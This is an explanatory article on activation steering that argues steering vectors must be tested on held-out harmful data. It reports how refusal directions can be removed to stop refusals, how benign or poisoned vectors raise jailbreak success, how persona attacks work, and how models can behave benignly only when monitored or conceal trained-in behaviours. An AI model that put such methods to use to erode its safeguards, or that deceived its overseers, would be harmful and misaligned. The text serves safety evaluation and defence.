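# Testing activation interventions on held-out safety data

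## Activation interventions and the data used to build them

An activation intervention changes the numbers a language model computes while it runs, without changing its weights, the parameters set in training. Researchers also call it activation steering. Usually, a developer adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state to make the model, for example, answer more honestly or refuse fewer requests. This requires access to the model's internals, so most published experiments use open models, whose weights anyone can download.

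Many developers build and tune an intervention on harmless prompts, then recommend it for situations where a wrong response would do harm, such as requests for help with a crime, pressure on the model to deceive, or instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. An effect found on the harmless prompts transfers if it recurs in these situations without refitting. Testing for transfer requires knowing which examples shaped the intervention and how, because those examples are no longer independent evidence about it.

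### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, uses 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's list on its own. Both add their output to the list instead of replacing it. Researchers call the running sum at a token's position the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the activation that most interventions read and change. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

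*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) records activations at the last token of a prompt, on the grounds that attention lets this token carry information from the whole prompt.

### A direction as a difference of means

Safety training teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests, but some models also learn to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to make a realistic-looking prop knife for a play.

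Suppose that a developer wants a vector that reduces over-refusal. The developer runs the model on harmless prompts that it answers and on harmless prompts that it wrongly refuses, records the activation at the same layer and token position each time, and averages within each set. The difference between the averages is the direction, or steering vector:

v = mean(h+) − mean(h−)

Here h+ stands for the activations on answered prompts and h− for those on refused prompts. When a new prompt comes in, the developer adds the vector to its activation h, multiplied by a coefficient α:

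h' = h + αv

In a simplified example, an activation has two entries instead of 4,096. Two answered prompts give (4, 1) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 2). Two refused prompts give (1, 4) and (3, 6), with mean (2, 5). The direction is v = (5, 2) − (2, 5) = (3, −3). A new over-refused prompt has the activation (2, 6). With α = 1, the intervention moves it to (5, 3), close to the mean for answered prompts. With α = 0.5, it moves half as far, to (3.5, 4.5). With α = 2, it moves to (8, 0), outside the range of the sample activations.

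Activations differ in size between layers and between models, so the same α can be a small change in one layer and a large one in another. The dose therefore has to relate the length of the added vector to the normal length of the activations. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) defines it as η = ‖αv‖ / r, where r is the average length of the unmodified activations at that layer. In the toy example, v has length 4.2 and the four sample activations have an average length of 5.4, so α = 1 is a dose of about 0.78.

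The formula also shifts harmful requests. With α = 1, a harmful request at (1, 6) that the model rightly refuses moves to (4, 3), which is closer to the average for answered requests than to the average for refused ones.

A developer can also remove a direction instead of adding it. If r̂ is the direction scaled to length one, then h' = h − (r̂·h)r̂ is the activation h without its component along r̂. In the example, this moves both the harmful request at (1, 6) and the answered average at (5, 2) to (3.5, 3.5), so they no longer differ along that direction.

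Two studies gave these methods their present form. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built directions from multiple-choice questions. They ran each question once with the answer letter that shows a behaviour such as sycophancy and once with the letter that shows its opposite, then subtracted the second set of activations from the first and averaged the differences across questions. Because the two versions differ in a single token, most of what is unrelated to the behaviour cancels out. At run time they added the averaged vector at every token position after the user's prompt. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction by subtracting the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones. In 13 open chat models of up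 to 72 billion parameters, removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

### What the data can decide

A small change in the contrast sets used to build a vector can produce a very different vector. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, computed an over-refusal direction by taking the mean activation on "pseudo-harmful" prompts (how to kill a Python process, for instance) and subtracting the mean on ordinary harmless ones. When they removed this direction from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model answered every prompt in a difficult pseudo-harmful set, up from 14.8 per cent, but it also complied with 46.1 per cent of harmful prompts, up from 2.3 per cent. They then computed a refusal direction from harmful prompts and removed the part of the over-refusal vector that overlapped with it.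 With the corrected vector, compliance on harmful prompts fell to 3.1 per cent, and the model still answered 65.6 per cent of the pseudo-harmful prompts.

Researchers must also choose a layer and a token position. Raj found that the most effective layers fell between 11 and 16 in three 32-layer models, but between 17 and 19 in Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers. *PatchBench* (2026) shortens the search with a rule of thumb, steering the middle half of the layers. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the last prompt token for Qwen3-8B and the fifth from the end for Llama-3.1-8B.

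Some interventions also have a gate, a rule for whether and how strongly to apply the vector, based on the model's activations. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several published versions, including a trigger that detects a pattern in the activations and a separate classifier that monitors them for signs of harm. A gate needs a threshold, which the developer has to choose using a set of scored prompts. In the over-refusal example, the developer might switch the vector off whenever a harmfulness score exceeds 0.7.

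The judge, the procedure that labels each reply, is easy to overlook. Studies in this field often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful or attacked inputs on which the model does what it should not, and an over-refusal rate, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking inputs that it refuses. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measures attack success with Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, and over-refusal by searching the replies for stock refusal phrases. Arditi and colleagues, who used both kinds of judge, point out that phrase matching cannot detect whether a reply is coherent or harmful. If a steered model produces gibberish, phrase matching counts the reply as compliant because it contains no refusal phrase.

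Last, the success criterion determines which candidate vector counts as best. Arditi and colleagues picked the direction whose removal most reduced refusal of harmful instructions, subject to three conditions: adding it had to induce refusal, removing it had to leave the output on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, and it had to come from the first 80 per cent of the layers. With a different criterion, they could have picked a different vector from the same candidates.

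The number of settings grows quickly. For each behaviour in each model, Raj first scanned every layer at α = −1 and α = +1, then tried nine values of α from −2 to 2 on each of the nine layers around the best one, for a total of 81 settings. Nine of these have α = 0, which leaves the model unmodified, so 72 are real interventions. The first scan adds 64 runs for a 32-layer model. A developer who also compared two token positions, three gating thresholds and two judges would have 972 settings instead of 81. When so many settings are compared on a small set of prompts, part of the best one's lead is due to luck.

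### Benign data, safety-relevant data and four roles

Benign data are inputs that ask for nothing harmful and contain no attack. Safety-relevant data are inputs on which a wrong response would be a safety failure. The prop knife input is benign even if its wording sounds alarming, and both contrast sets in the toy example are benign too. A developer can build a vector that weakens refusal without using any harmful requests.

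*Steering Externalities* (2026) extracts a direction towards compliance from 100 harmless questions in Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, with each question paired with a compliant and a refusing answer. It builds a second vector, which makes the model reply in the data format JSON, from instructions with and without a request for that format. *PatchBench* also uses benign prompts with refusing and compliant endings, but to make a model refuse more. It takes only the direction from these prompts and sets the intervention's strength on a validation set that includes harmful prompts.

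It therefore helps to sort the examples by what they decided.

| Role | What the examples decide | In the over-refusal example |
|---|---|---|
| Construction set | The direction | Harmless prompts that the model answers, and harmless prompts that it refuses |
| Selection set | The layer, dose, threshold or method | Further over-refused prompts, ideally with harmful requests, on which the developer compares settings |
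| Held-out set | Nothing about the intervention | New prompts of both kinds, which measure the chosen setting |
| Sealed set | Nothing about the intervention | A held-out set under lock, which the developer opens once, after fixing the configuration and the pass criteria |

A configuration is frozen when nobody can change its direction, layer, dose or gating any more.

A dataset's role depends on how the developer used it, whatever it is called. Panickssery and colleagues tested their vectors on 50 questions per behaviour that they described as held-out. They had not used these questions to compute the vectors, but they did use them to compare all the layers, which makes the questions a selection set. This probably distorted the results only slightly, since the effect peaked at similar layers for every behaviour. For *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025)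 split each concept's test instructions in two, chose the dose on one half and scored it on the other. Raj divided each behaviour's data into three sets and ruled out any reselection after the final test. For refusal, Raj used 275 examples for construction, 92 for selection and 91 for the final test. The work is a single-author preprint on models of seven to eight billion parameters, but the design would work for models of any size.

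Goyal and Daumé carried out the over-refusal project roughly as described in the table, on four open models of two to eight billion parameters. They used 256 examples for construction and 100 for selection, and measured the result on separate test queries, including a set of over-refused prompts from a different source. They tried five values of α and kept the one with the largest gap between compliance on pseudo-harmful prompts and compliance on harmful prompts. An invented example shows why the harmful prompts matter. Suppose α = 1 gets answers to 90 per cent of the over-refused prompts and 5 per cent of the harmful ones, while α = 2 gets answers to 97 and 20 per cent. Selecting on benign data alone would favour α = 2, but α = 1 has the larger gap, at 85 points against 77. Steering involved the same trade-off in *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that take spoken requests. It lowered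 over-refusal somewhat, but could also lower refusal of harmful queries.

### Why developers work on benign data

Harmful prompts are useful in selection, but developers often do without them, partly because they are in short supply. Alpaca-style instructions are plentiful and easy to label, whereas JailbreakBench, one of the standard sets of harmful requests, has 100 of them. The shortage is worse for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception. Researchers have found it hard to get most models to deceive at all in their default assistant persona, so they put the model in a fictional scenario that encourages deception. They then cannot be sure whether the model is deceiving someone or playing a role.

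Safety training makes failures rare. Wang and colleagues measured 2.3 per cent compliance with harmful requests in the unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat. At that rate, a developer would need more than 4,000 harmful prompts to collect 100 cases of compliance.

Harmful material is also unpleasant and risky to handle. *DANGERLENS* (2026) reports that annotation exposed two people to requests about violence, self-harm and sexual exploitation, and recommends access controls, logging and institutional review for anyone who stores such data. *Beyond English and Evasion* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, releases its data only on request and withholds every prompt that asks for specific harmful procedures. These precautions are reasonable, but they may prevent other developers from testing on the prompts that matter most.

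A harmful prompt that helped to choose the steering strength cannot also show that this strength works on new prompts. A developer who has 100 harmful requests and uses 50 for selection has only 50 left for testing. Even if the steered model refuses all 50, its true failure rate could still be almost 6 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If the developer kept all 100 for testing and the model refused every one, that upper limit would be 3 per cent.

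## Why good results on benign prompts do not establish safety

A developer who has built an intervention from benign prompts might also test it only on benign prompts, and release the steered model if it does well on them. *Steering Externalities*, a February 2026 preprint, examines the possible consequences. In its scenario, a company steers its own model to make it more useful and then sells access to it. Customers, some of them hostile, can send prompts and read the replies, but they cannot see or change the steering vector.

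### Two vectors that passed their benign tests

The first is the compliance vector, built from harmless Alpaca questions. The study finds its direction with principal component analysis rather than by subtracting one mean from the other. This analysis finds the line along which the recorded activations vary most, and the study points the vector towards the compliant end of that line. It adds the vector at nine layers, with α at about 1.3.

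The second, the JSON vector, is an ordinary difference of means from 400 pairs of instructions, but its strength adapts to each input:

h' = h + (z̄ − u·h)u

Here u is the direction scaled to length one, u·h is the activation's component along u, and z̄ is the average component on prompts that ask for JSON. If z̄ is 4 and a new activation has a component of 1, the intervention adds 3 to that component. If the component is already 4, the intervention adds nothing.

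Both vectors did well enough on benign prompts that a company would have released them. On 100 new Alpaca prompts, the compliance vector lowered refusals from 9 to 6 per cent in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 2 to 0 per cent in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 18 to 1 per cent in Gemma-7B-it. An automated comparison of answer quality also favoured the steered version of all three models. On 100 prompts that called for JSON, the second vector raised the share of valid output from 61 to 74 per cent in Llama-2, 63 to 69 per cent in Llama-3 and 69 to 81 per cent in Gemma.

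The study then sent the same models the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark, first as written and then through CoP, an automated attack that repeatedly revises a request based on the model's replies. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Harmful requests | Unsteered | JSON vector | Compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | As written | 0 | 11.5 | 16 |
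| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Under attack | 77 | 88.75 | 94.25 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | As written | 2 | 20 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Under attack | 71 | 79.5 | 81.25 |
| Gemma-7B-it | As written | 3.25 | 15.5 | 25.5 |
| Gemma-7B-it | Under attack | 71 | 90.25 | 93.5 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 8 of the 400 plain requests before steering, 80 with the JSON vector and 154 with the compliance vector.

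The JSON result is stronger evidence than the compliance result, even though the numbers are smaller, because a request for a data format has nothing to do with refusal and the study chose the layer for this vector purely by how much valid JSON it produced. To set the compliance vector's strength, the study tested five values of α on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using both answer quality on harmless questions and refusals on 100 harmful ones, where it treated a low refusal rate as desirable. This choice may account for part of the jump to 38.5 per cent. A developer who wanted the model to keep refusing harmful requests could have used the same 100 questions to pick a weaker setting.

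The size of the damage from the JSON vector is also less certain than the table suggests. On SorryBench, another collection of harmful requests, the vector lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate by only 2 percentage points according to one automated judge and 3 according to another. But the first judge put the unsteered model's refusal rate at 25 per cent and the second put it at 86 per cent, so at least one of them must measure this model's refusals poorly. Still, both judges found that both vectors reduced refusals in all three models.

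Smaller tests with other attacks and models gave similar results. Either vector raised the success rates of two further automated attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, although one of the increases, from 10 to 14 per cent, was a difference of two requests out of 50. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the compliance vector raised attack success from 0 to 6 per cent on plain requests and from 62 to 84 per cent under CoP, again on 50 requests.

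The introduction to the *Steering Externalities* preprint gives attack success rates of nearly 99 per cent, but the highest figure in its results is 94.25 per cent. The later abstract, for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, adds truthfulness and reasoning vectors to those it links to weaker safety. It also makes a more cautious claim, that benign steering "can erode" a model's safety margin, whereas the preprint claimed that it does so "systematically".

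### How one shift affects different prompts

The preprint's explanation has two parts, and the first concerns the start of the reply. The steered and unsteered models' next-token probabilities differed most in the first few tokens, especially on harmful requests. In these tokens, a chat model begins either an apology or an answer. Since it predicts each token from the ones before it, a model that has begun to answer tends to continue.

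Steering also moves the activations of harmful prompts towards the region where those of harmless prompts lie. In the unsteered model, a simple linear classifier can separate the two groups at every layer. In a two-dimensional map of layer 30 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, steering with the compliance vector put 60.8 per cent of harmful prompts on the harmless side of the boundary, and steering with the JSON vector put 58.2 per cent there.

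These percentages are weak evidence. The mapping technique, t-SNE, reduces thousands of dimensions to two and distorts distances, and the preprint describes the boundary as illustrative. The percentages also don't match the model's behaviour. The two vectors moved almost the same number of prompts across the boundary, yet the compliance vector led to nearly twice as many harmful replies.

The basic idea is easier to see with an invented refusal score. Suppose that a model computes a score s = w·h + b from the activation h, where w is a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts and b is a constant. The logistic function turns the score into a probability of refusal:

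P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

At s = 0, the model is as likely to refuse as to answer. Adding αv to the activation changes the score to s + α(w·v). The added term does not depend on the prompt, so every prompt's score moves by the same amount. Suppose a vector added for some benign purpose happens to lower every score by 2.

| Prompt | Score before | Refusal before | Score after | Refusal after |
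|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless request | −5 | 0.7% | −7 | 0.1% |
| Harmless request that looks suspicious | −1 | 27% | −3 | 5% |
| Borderline harmful request | 1 | 73% | −1 | 27% |
| Blatantly harmful request | 5 | 99% | 3 | 95% |

On 100 ordinary harmless prompts, the developer would expect about one refusal before steering and none after it. A vector with no effect on refusal would give almost the same result. If the test also includes harmless prompts that look suspicious, the developer sees refusals drop from 27 to 5 per cent and counts this as an improvement. The developer can only find out that the model also refuses fewer harmful prompts by testing them. Most of the lost refusals are on borderline harmful prompts, which the model now usually answers.

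The same arithmetic explains why a vector can look fairly safe on plain harmful requests and much worse under attack. A jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past a model's safety training, also lowers the score. If it lowers the score for the blatantly harmful request from 5 to 1, the unsteered model still refuses 73 per cent of the time. Adding the vector lowers the score to −1 and the refusal rate to 27 per cent. The vector therefore reduces refusal by 46 percentage points under attack, compared with 4 without the attack.

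However, once an attack has pushed most requests past the threshold, a vector can add little. This may be why the compliance vector raised attack success in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 36.5 points on plain requests but by only 10.25 points under CoP, which already succeeded 71 per cent of the time without steering. The comparison is not exact, because CoP adapts its prompts to the model it attacks.

If the vector had moved the score by +2 instead, refusal of the suspicious-looking harmless requests would have risen from 27 to 73 per cent, and a benign test would have shown that the model refused too much. But no number of benign prompts can show that a vector makes a model refuse too little, because none of them is a request that the model ought to refuse.

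Good results on benign prompts can hide deliberate tampering as well as accidental harm. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes poisoned vectors that keep their advertised benign effect while increasing compliance with harmful requests.

### Adding harmful examples to the construction set

If the problem comes from a construction set in which the desired reply always complies, adding harmful requests that should be refused might fix it. *Steering Externalities* tests this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a new vector built from 50 harmless Alpaca instructions, for which the desired reply complies, and 50 harmful BeaverTails requests, for which the desired reply refuses. A direction that only lowers refusal no longer separates desired from undesired replies in such a set.

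On plain HarmBench requests, attack success fell from 36 per cent with the compliance vector to 5 per cent with the mixed one. Under the CoP attack, it fell only from 93 to 76 per cent. The unsteered model's rates in this run were 4 per cent on plain requests and 73 per cent under CoP, so the compliance vector had added 32 and 20 percentage points, and the mixed vector added 1 and 3. Nearly all of the remaining 76 per cent therefore reflects the unsteered model's vulnerability to CoP, which the mixed vector did not reduce.

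It is harder to tell whether the mixed vector is still useful. The unsteered model refused 2 per cent of harmless prompts. The mixed vector reduced this to 1 per cent, and the compliance vector reduced it to 0 per cent. With so few refusals to begin with, the test cannot distinguish a vector that safely reduces over-refusal from one that does very little. Gemma-7B-it would have been a better test case because it refused 18 per cent of harmless prompts before steering.

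Results also vary between runs. In the main experiment, the compliance vector added about 10 points under CoP to the same model, half as much as in this one, so differences of a few points are weak evidence. The preprint also presents the remedy as a preliminary study. However, the harmful examples came from a different dataset than the test requests, which matters for any protection that developers fit to safety data.

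### Random directions and features with innocent names

The compliance vector was meant to reduce refusals, so it is not very surprising that it also reduced refusals that should have stayed. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead steered with random directions, which were not chosen for any purpose. Other researchers use random directions as a control, to check that a chosen direction does more than noise would, but this paper tested how the random directions themselves affect refusal.

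The researchers drew 1,000 random directions for each of three models and added them, one at a time, at the middle layer while the model answered the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They scaled each direction to 0.75 times the average activation length for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.5 times for Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon3 7B. No model complied with any request without steering. Steering raised the average compliance rate to 4.6 per cent for Llama and 3.8 per cent for Qwen. The study's headline range, an increase from 0 to between 1 and 13 per cent, covers different models and prompts. In Llama alone, the rate ranged from 0.1 per cent for requests about economic harm to 13 per cent for fraud and deception.

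A dose of 0.75 is large, but an ordinary capability test would not have ruled it out. At this dose, Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, fell by less than 1 per cent, and the researchers chose doses that left general ability largely intact. They also counted incoherent replies as safe, so the figures for harmful replies do not include them. They checked 100 replies that their automated judge had labelled harmful and agreed with 94 of the labels.

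They then repeated the experiment in Llama with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. Each also has a direction, so a developer can look up a concept and strengthen it by adding its direction to the activations. The average compliance rate over 1,000 features was again 4.6 per cent.

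The tie is somewhat misleading because the features were applied at layer 19, while the random directions were applied at the middle layer, where random steering did more damage than it did late in the network. In a like-for-like comparison on a single request, compliance rates were 1 to 4 points higher with the features than with random directions.

Steering with 817 of the 1,000 features made the model comply with at least one of the 100 requests. The most harmful feature, which represents modal verbs such as "might" and "could", made it comply with 35. The researchers showed that another harmful feature, which represents brand identity, also broke refusals through a commercial steering service at its default settings. A feature that makes the model write in Portuguese did the same in one of their examples. A reviewer would not have identified these features as dangerous from their names.

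A feature that made the model comply with a request in one category of harm was also often hardly more likely than average to do so in another. If compliance depended only on the refusal score in the invented example, a vector that overcame a firm refusal would also overcome every weak one. Korznikov and colleagues found only a faint tendency of this kind. A single threshold therefore roughly describes what a compliance vector does, but it cannot fully explain the effects of random directions and features.

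A small safety test is also unreliable when failures are scattered. If a vector makes a model comply with 4.6 per cent of harmful requests, the model still has a 62 per cent chance of refusing all ten requests in a ten-prompt test. A developer who sees ten refusals on well-known harmful prompts therefore has little evidence that the vector is safe.

### Vectors that weaken or strengthen refusal

A developer cannot predict the effect of one particular vector from average rates over a thousand directions. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited nine vectors built with the multiple-choice method of Panickssery and colleagues. The behaviours included sycophancy, openness, hallucination and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. None of these behaviours is explicitly about refusing requests. The audit covered six models from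 the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

The audit followed a developer's usual routine. It first chose layers where the vectors had a strong effect on benign prompts, then sent the steered models the harmful requests from JailbreakBench, both plain and combined with two simple fixed-template attacks.

On plain requests, steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. Under the template attacks, some vectors raised it by more than 30 points, with a maximum of 57, and others lowered it by up to 50. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally weakened refusal, but steering towards coordination with other AIs or opposition to LGBTQ rights strengthened it. Reversing a vector's sign roughly reversed its effect.

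One of the audit's examples appears to show the threshold effect. Qwen2.5 14B, steered towards sycophancy, refused a plain request for help with counterfeiting money but complied under each of the two attacks. The unsteered model refused all three versions.

Only some vectors built from benign data make a model less safe, and the behaviour's name is a poor guide to which ones do. Capability tests are little better, because they don't measure whether the model has become easier to attack. Li and colleagues tested three of the nine vectors on MMLU and a trivia benchmark and describe the scores as virtually unchanged. Most shifts were under 5 points, but some were larger. For example, MMLU scores fell by 8.5 points for Llama 2 7B and rose by 12.3 for Qwen2.5 7B.

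False refusals on harmless prompts mainly help detect whether an intervention makes a model too cautious, not whether it makes the model easier to attack, as the invented score suggests. In the Qwen models, the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights made attacks less successful but sharply increased false refusals. A vector for self-awareness made attacks more successful but reduced false refusals. A developer who saw only the benign results would reject the first vector and prefer the second.

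To find the cause, Li and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model, using the method of Arditi and colleagues, and compared each steering vector with it. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Attacks succeeded more often with vectors that pointed against the refusal direction and less often with vectors that pointed along it. Under one of the attacks, the correlation between cosine similarity and attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no such pattern under that attack, though it did under the other one and on plain requests. Each correlation rests on only nine vectors, but a pattern this consistent across models is unlikely to be chance.

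This suggests repairing a vector by subtracting the part that lies along the refusal direction, much as Wang and colleagues did with their over-refusal vector. In the audit, this helped much less than in their study. For the models above 3 billion parameters, it typically reduced the average change in attack success by 15 to 25 per cent. For example, in Qwen2.5 14B under one of the attacks, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

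Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the component the correction removed. Most of the effect remains without the overlap, so the overlap is more useful as a warning sign than as an explanation. A 2026 workshop paper listed by the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) instead uses optimisation to find the direction to remove. It reports that removing this direction restores safety, even against types of attack that the search did not include, and weakens the intended effect only slightly.

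Low overlap with the refusal direction does not show that a vector is safe either. Korznikov and colleagues compared the 30 most harmful features in their study with Llama's refusal direction and found an average cosine similarity of 0.027, which is nearly perpendicular. The modal-verb feature, which led the model to comply with 35 harmful requests, had a similarity of 0.005. A developer who screened vectors by their overlap with refusal would have accepted this feature, and only a test on harmful requests would have caught it.

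## Directions and maps built from harmless data, tested on safety behaviour

Some interventions keep working on safety tests that were not used to build them. These results are easy to overstate, because usually only one component of the intervention came from harmless data: the direction, the prompt used to fit it, or a map that transfers it to a larger model. Researchers often chose the other components, especially the dose, by looking at how the model handled harmful requests.

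### One honesty direction, four kinds of dishonesty

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) extracted an honesty direction from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested it in four settings different from the one it came from.

Their construction set has 50 scenarios. In each, the system prompt gives the model a role and describes a mistake it made earlier, such as missing a security hole in a code review. The affected user then asks about the work. The researchers ran every scenario twice, once with a closing instruction to report truthfully and once with an instruction to deflect, and averaged the activations over each reply. They trained a linear classifier on these averages to separate honest from dishonest replies, and used its weights, scaled to length one, as the direction. This direction is almost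 the same as the one given by the difference between the mean honest and mean dishonest activations.

These examples are safety-relevant rather than harmless, because an instruction to hide a mistake from the person it affects is pressure to deceive. The direction did come from a clean model, the ordinary released version, and two of the four tests applied it to copies that had since learned to misbehave through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset.

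The classifier also provides a boundary, m, between honest and dishonest activations, and the researchers used it as a gate. For every token, they computed the component of the activation along the direction, ρ = v̂·h, and intervened only if ρ was below m. They compared two rules for the size of the change:

Target rule: h' = h + (s − ρ)v̂

Mirror rule: h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

Here s is a fixed value well inside the honest range. Suppose m is 4 and s is 8. The target rule moves tokens at 3 and 3.9 to 8. With α = 1, the mirror rule moves the token at 3 to 5 and the token at 3.9 to 4.1. Neither rule moves a token at 6.

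The results for Llama-3.3-70B, in per cent, were as follows.

| Setting | Measure | Comparison | Target rule | Mirror rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Honesty score | 53.6 | 81.2 | 75.5 |
| Among Us | Games won by the crewmates | 49 | 95 | 80 |
| AuditBench | Hidden behaviours discovered | about 40 | 80 to 90 | 80 to 90 |
| Emergent misalignment | Honesty score on MASK | 46.2 | 79.4 | 74.6 |

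MASK is a benchmark that instructs models to lie about facts they know. Among Us is a game in which two impostors have to deceive the other players, called crewmates, to win. The researchers steered only the impostors, so more wins for the crewmates suggest that the impostors lied less or lied less well. AuditBench contains models with a hidden behaviour that they have learned not to admit, and an AI investigator tries to uncover it. The last setting uses a copy of Llama that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial data.

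The settings cover lies demanded by a prompt, lies that help win a game, and concealment learned in training. A direction that captured only the wording of the 50 scenarios would be unlikely to help in all of them. The gains on MASK and in Among Us also appeared in a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, with its own direction.

Unlike the baselines in the other three comparisons, the AuditBench figure of about 40 per cent comes from an investigator with access to an older honesty-steering tool, rather than from an unsteered model. An investigator without any steering tool found a similar 42 to 44 per cent of the hidden behaviours, so the improvement does not depend on the choice of baseline.

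In the main text, the researchers state that they used the same vector in the four new settings, but not whether they used the same layer and dose. They had originally tried every layer and a range of doses on their own test scenarios, and kept the layer and dose that gave the most honest replies while the text remained at least 90 per cent as coherent as the normal model's. Those scenarios therefore served as a selection set. If the researchers adjusted the dose for each new setting, the results show that the direction transfers, but they are weaker evidence of how a fixed configuration would perform.

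The target rule gets the highest scores but also does more damage. In Llama, many tokens from ordinary harmless tasks fall near or below the honesty boundary. The target rule pushes every token below the boundary up to s, a large, unnecessary change, while the mirror rule barely moves those close to it. On everyday instructions, the target rule's answers beat the unsteered model's only about 9 per cent of the time, against 42 per cent for the mirror rule, where 50 per cent would mean no loss of quality. An impostor this impaired may lose at Among Us for reasons other than honesty, so the mirror rule's 80 per cent is better evidence of honesty than the target rule's 95 per cent.

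Fine-tuning had made the misaligned copy less honest, and steering raised its honesty above the normal model's 56.3 per cent. Other misbehaviour was harder to correct. Fine-tuning had raised the rate of misaligned replies from 0 to 40.7 per cent, and steering lowered it to 24.2 per cent with the target rule and 20.8 per cent with the mirror rule. The direction seems to still work after fine-tuning, but it mainly corrected dishonesty, as it was built to do.

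Herbster and colleagues report that earlier honesty steering cut dishonesty on MASK by about 15 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the target rule, and that the creators of the Among Us test found steering ineffective. Herbster and colleagues attribute much of the difference to better contrast data and a careful search for the layer to steer. If they are right, whether an honesty vector transfers depends heavily on how a developer builds and selects it, and a good result for one vector is little evidence about another.

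### A vector fitted on one overseen prompt

The honesty direction required examples of dishonest replies. A developer who worries that a model behaves well only when watched has no examples of the bad behaviour. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), whom Herbster and colleagues cite as part of their motivation, developed a method that can work without such examples. An optimiser starts with an arbitrary vector and adjusts it until adding it makes a chosen reply more or less likely on a single prompt. The researchers then apply the vector to other prompts.

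The test used Poser, a collection of 24 models that choose between a harmful and a benign action in fictional scenarios. Half of the models always choose the benign action. The other half do so only if the scenario suggests that someone is monitoring them. The rules allow a developer to use only prompts on which both kinds of model behave well.

Poser had already tried to build a vector from such prompts by subtracting activations. Adding the vector to a deceptive model made it choose harmful actions, but so did subtracting it. If the vector had marked the difference between good and bad behaviour, adding and subtracting it should have had opposite effects.

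Dunefsky and Cohan fitted several vectors for one of the deceptive models, each on a single overseen prompt. Adding the best vector turned 93.4 per cent of the model's benign choices on overseen prompts into harmful ones. More importantly, subtracting it turned 83.4 per cent of the harmful choices on unobserved prompts into benign ones, while changing only 1.1 per cent of the choices that were already benign.

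In this experiment, the prompt is the harmless component. The vector was optimised without examples of the model misbehaving, yet it controlled the misbehaviour. However, each Poser prompt lists both actions, so the vector can be optimised towards the harmful one even though the model would not choose it. A developer looking for unknown misbehaviour in a real model would not have such a list.

The 83.4 per cent is also probably somewhat too high an estimate for new prompts, because it comes from the best of several vectors, which the researchers identified by its results on the test prompts. The effect varied with the prompt used for fitting, although the median vector among the longer ones also did well. These results all come from one model, which its creators had trained to respond to exactly this kind of scenario.

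### The Assistant Axis and attacks that change the persona

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built a direction from harmless data to measure how far a chat model has moved from its usual character, the helpful assistant, towards another character. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers told each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and asked it 240 questions in every role, including how it views people who take credit for others' work. They used five instructions per role, which produced 1,200 replies for each, and collected another 1,200 in which the model answered as itself. The Assistant Axis is the model's mean activation when answering as itself minus its mean activation over the roles it fully adopted. A few of the roles are villains, such as a saboteur, but the researchers did not ask for anything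 harmful.

The safety test paired harmful questions with jailbreaks that tell the model to become someone who would help with them. The researchers sampled 1,100 of these pairs. The models gave harmful replies in 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of cases with the persona, and in 0.5 to 4.5 per cent with the question alone. Adding the axis to the activations, which moves the model towards the assistant, significantly reduced harmful replies. The model often still engaged with the topic but gave a harmless answer. For instance, when asked as an "eco-extremist" how to disrupt a business, Llama suggested a boycott instead of sabotage.

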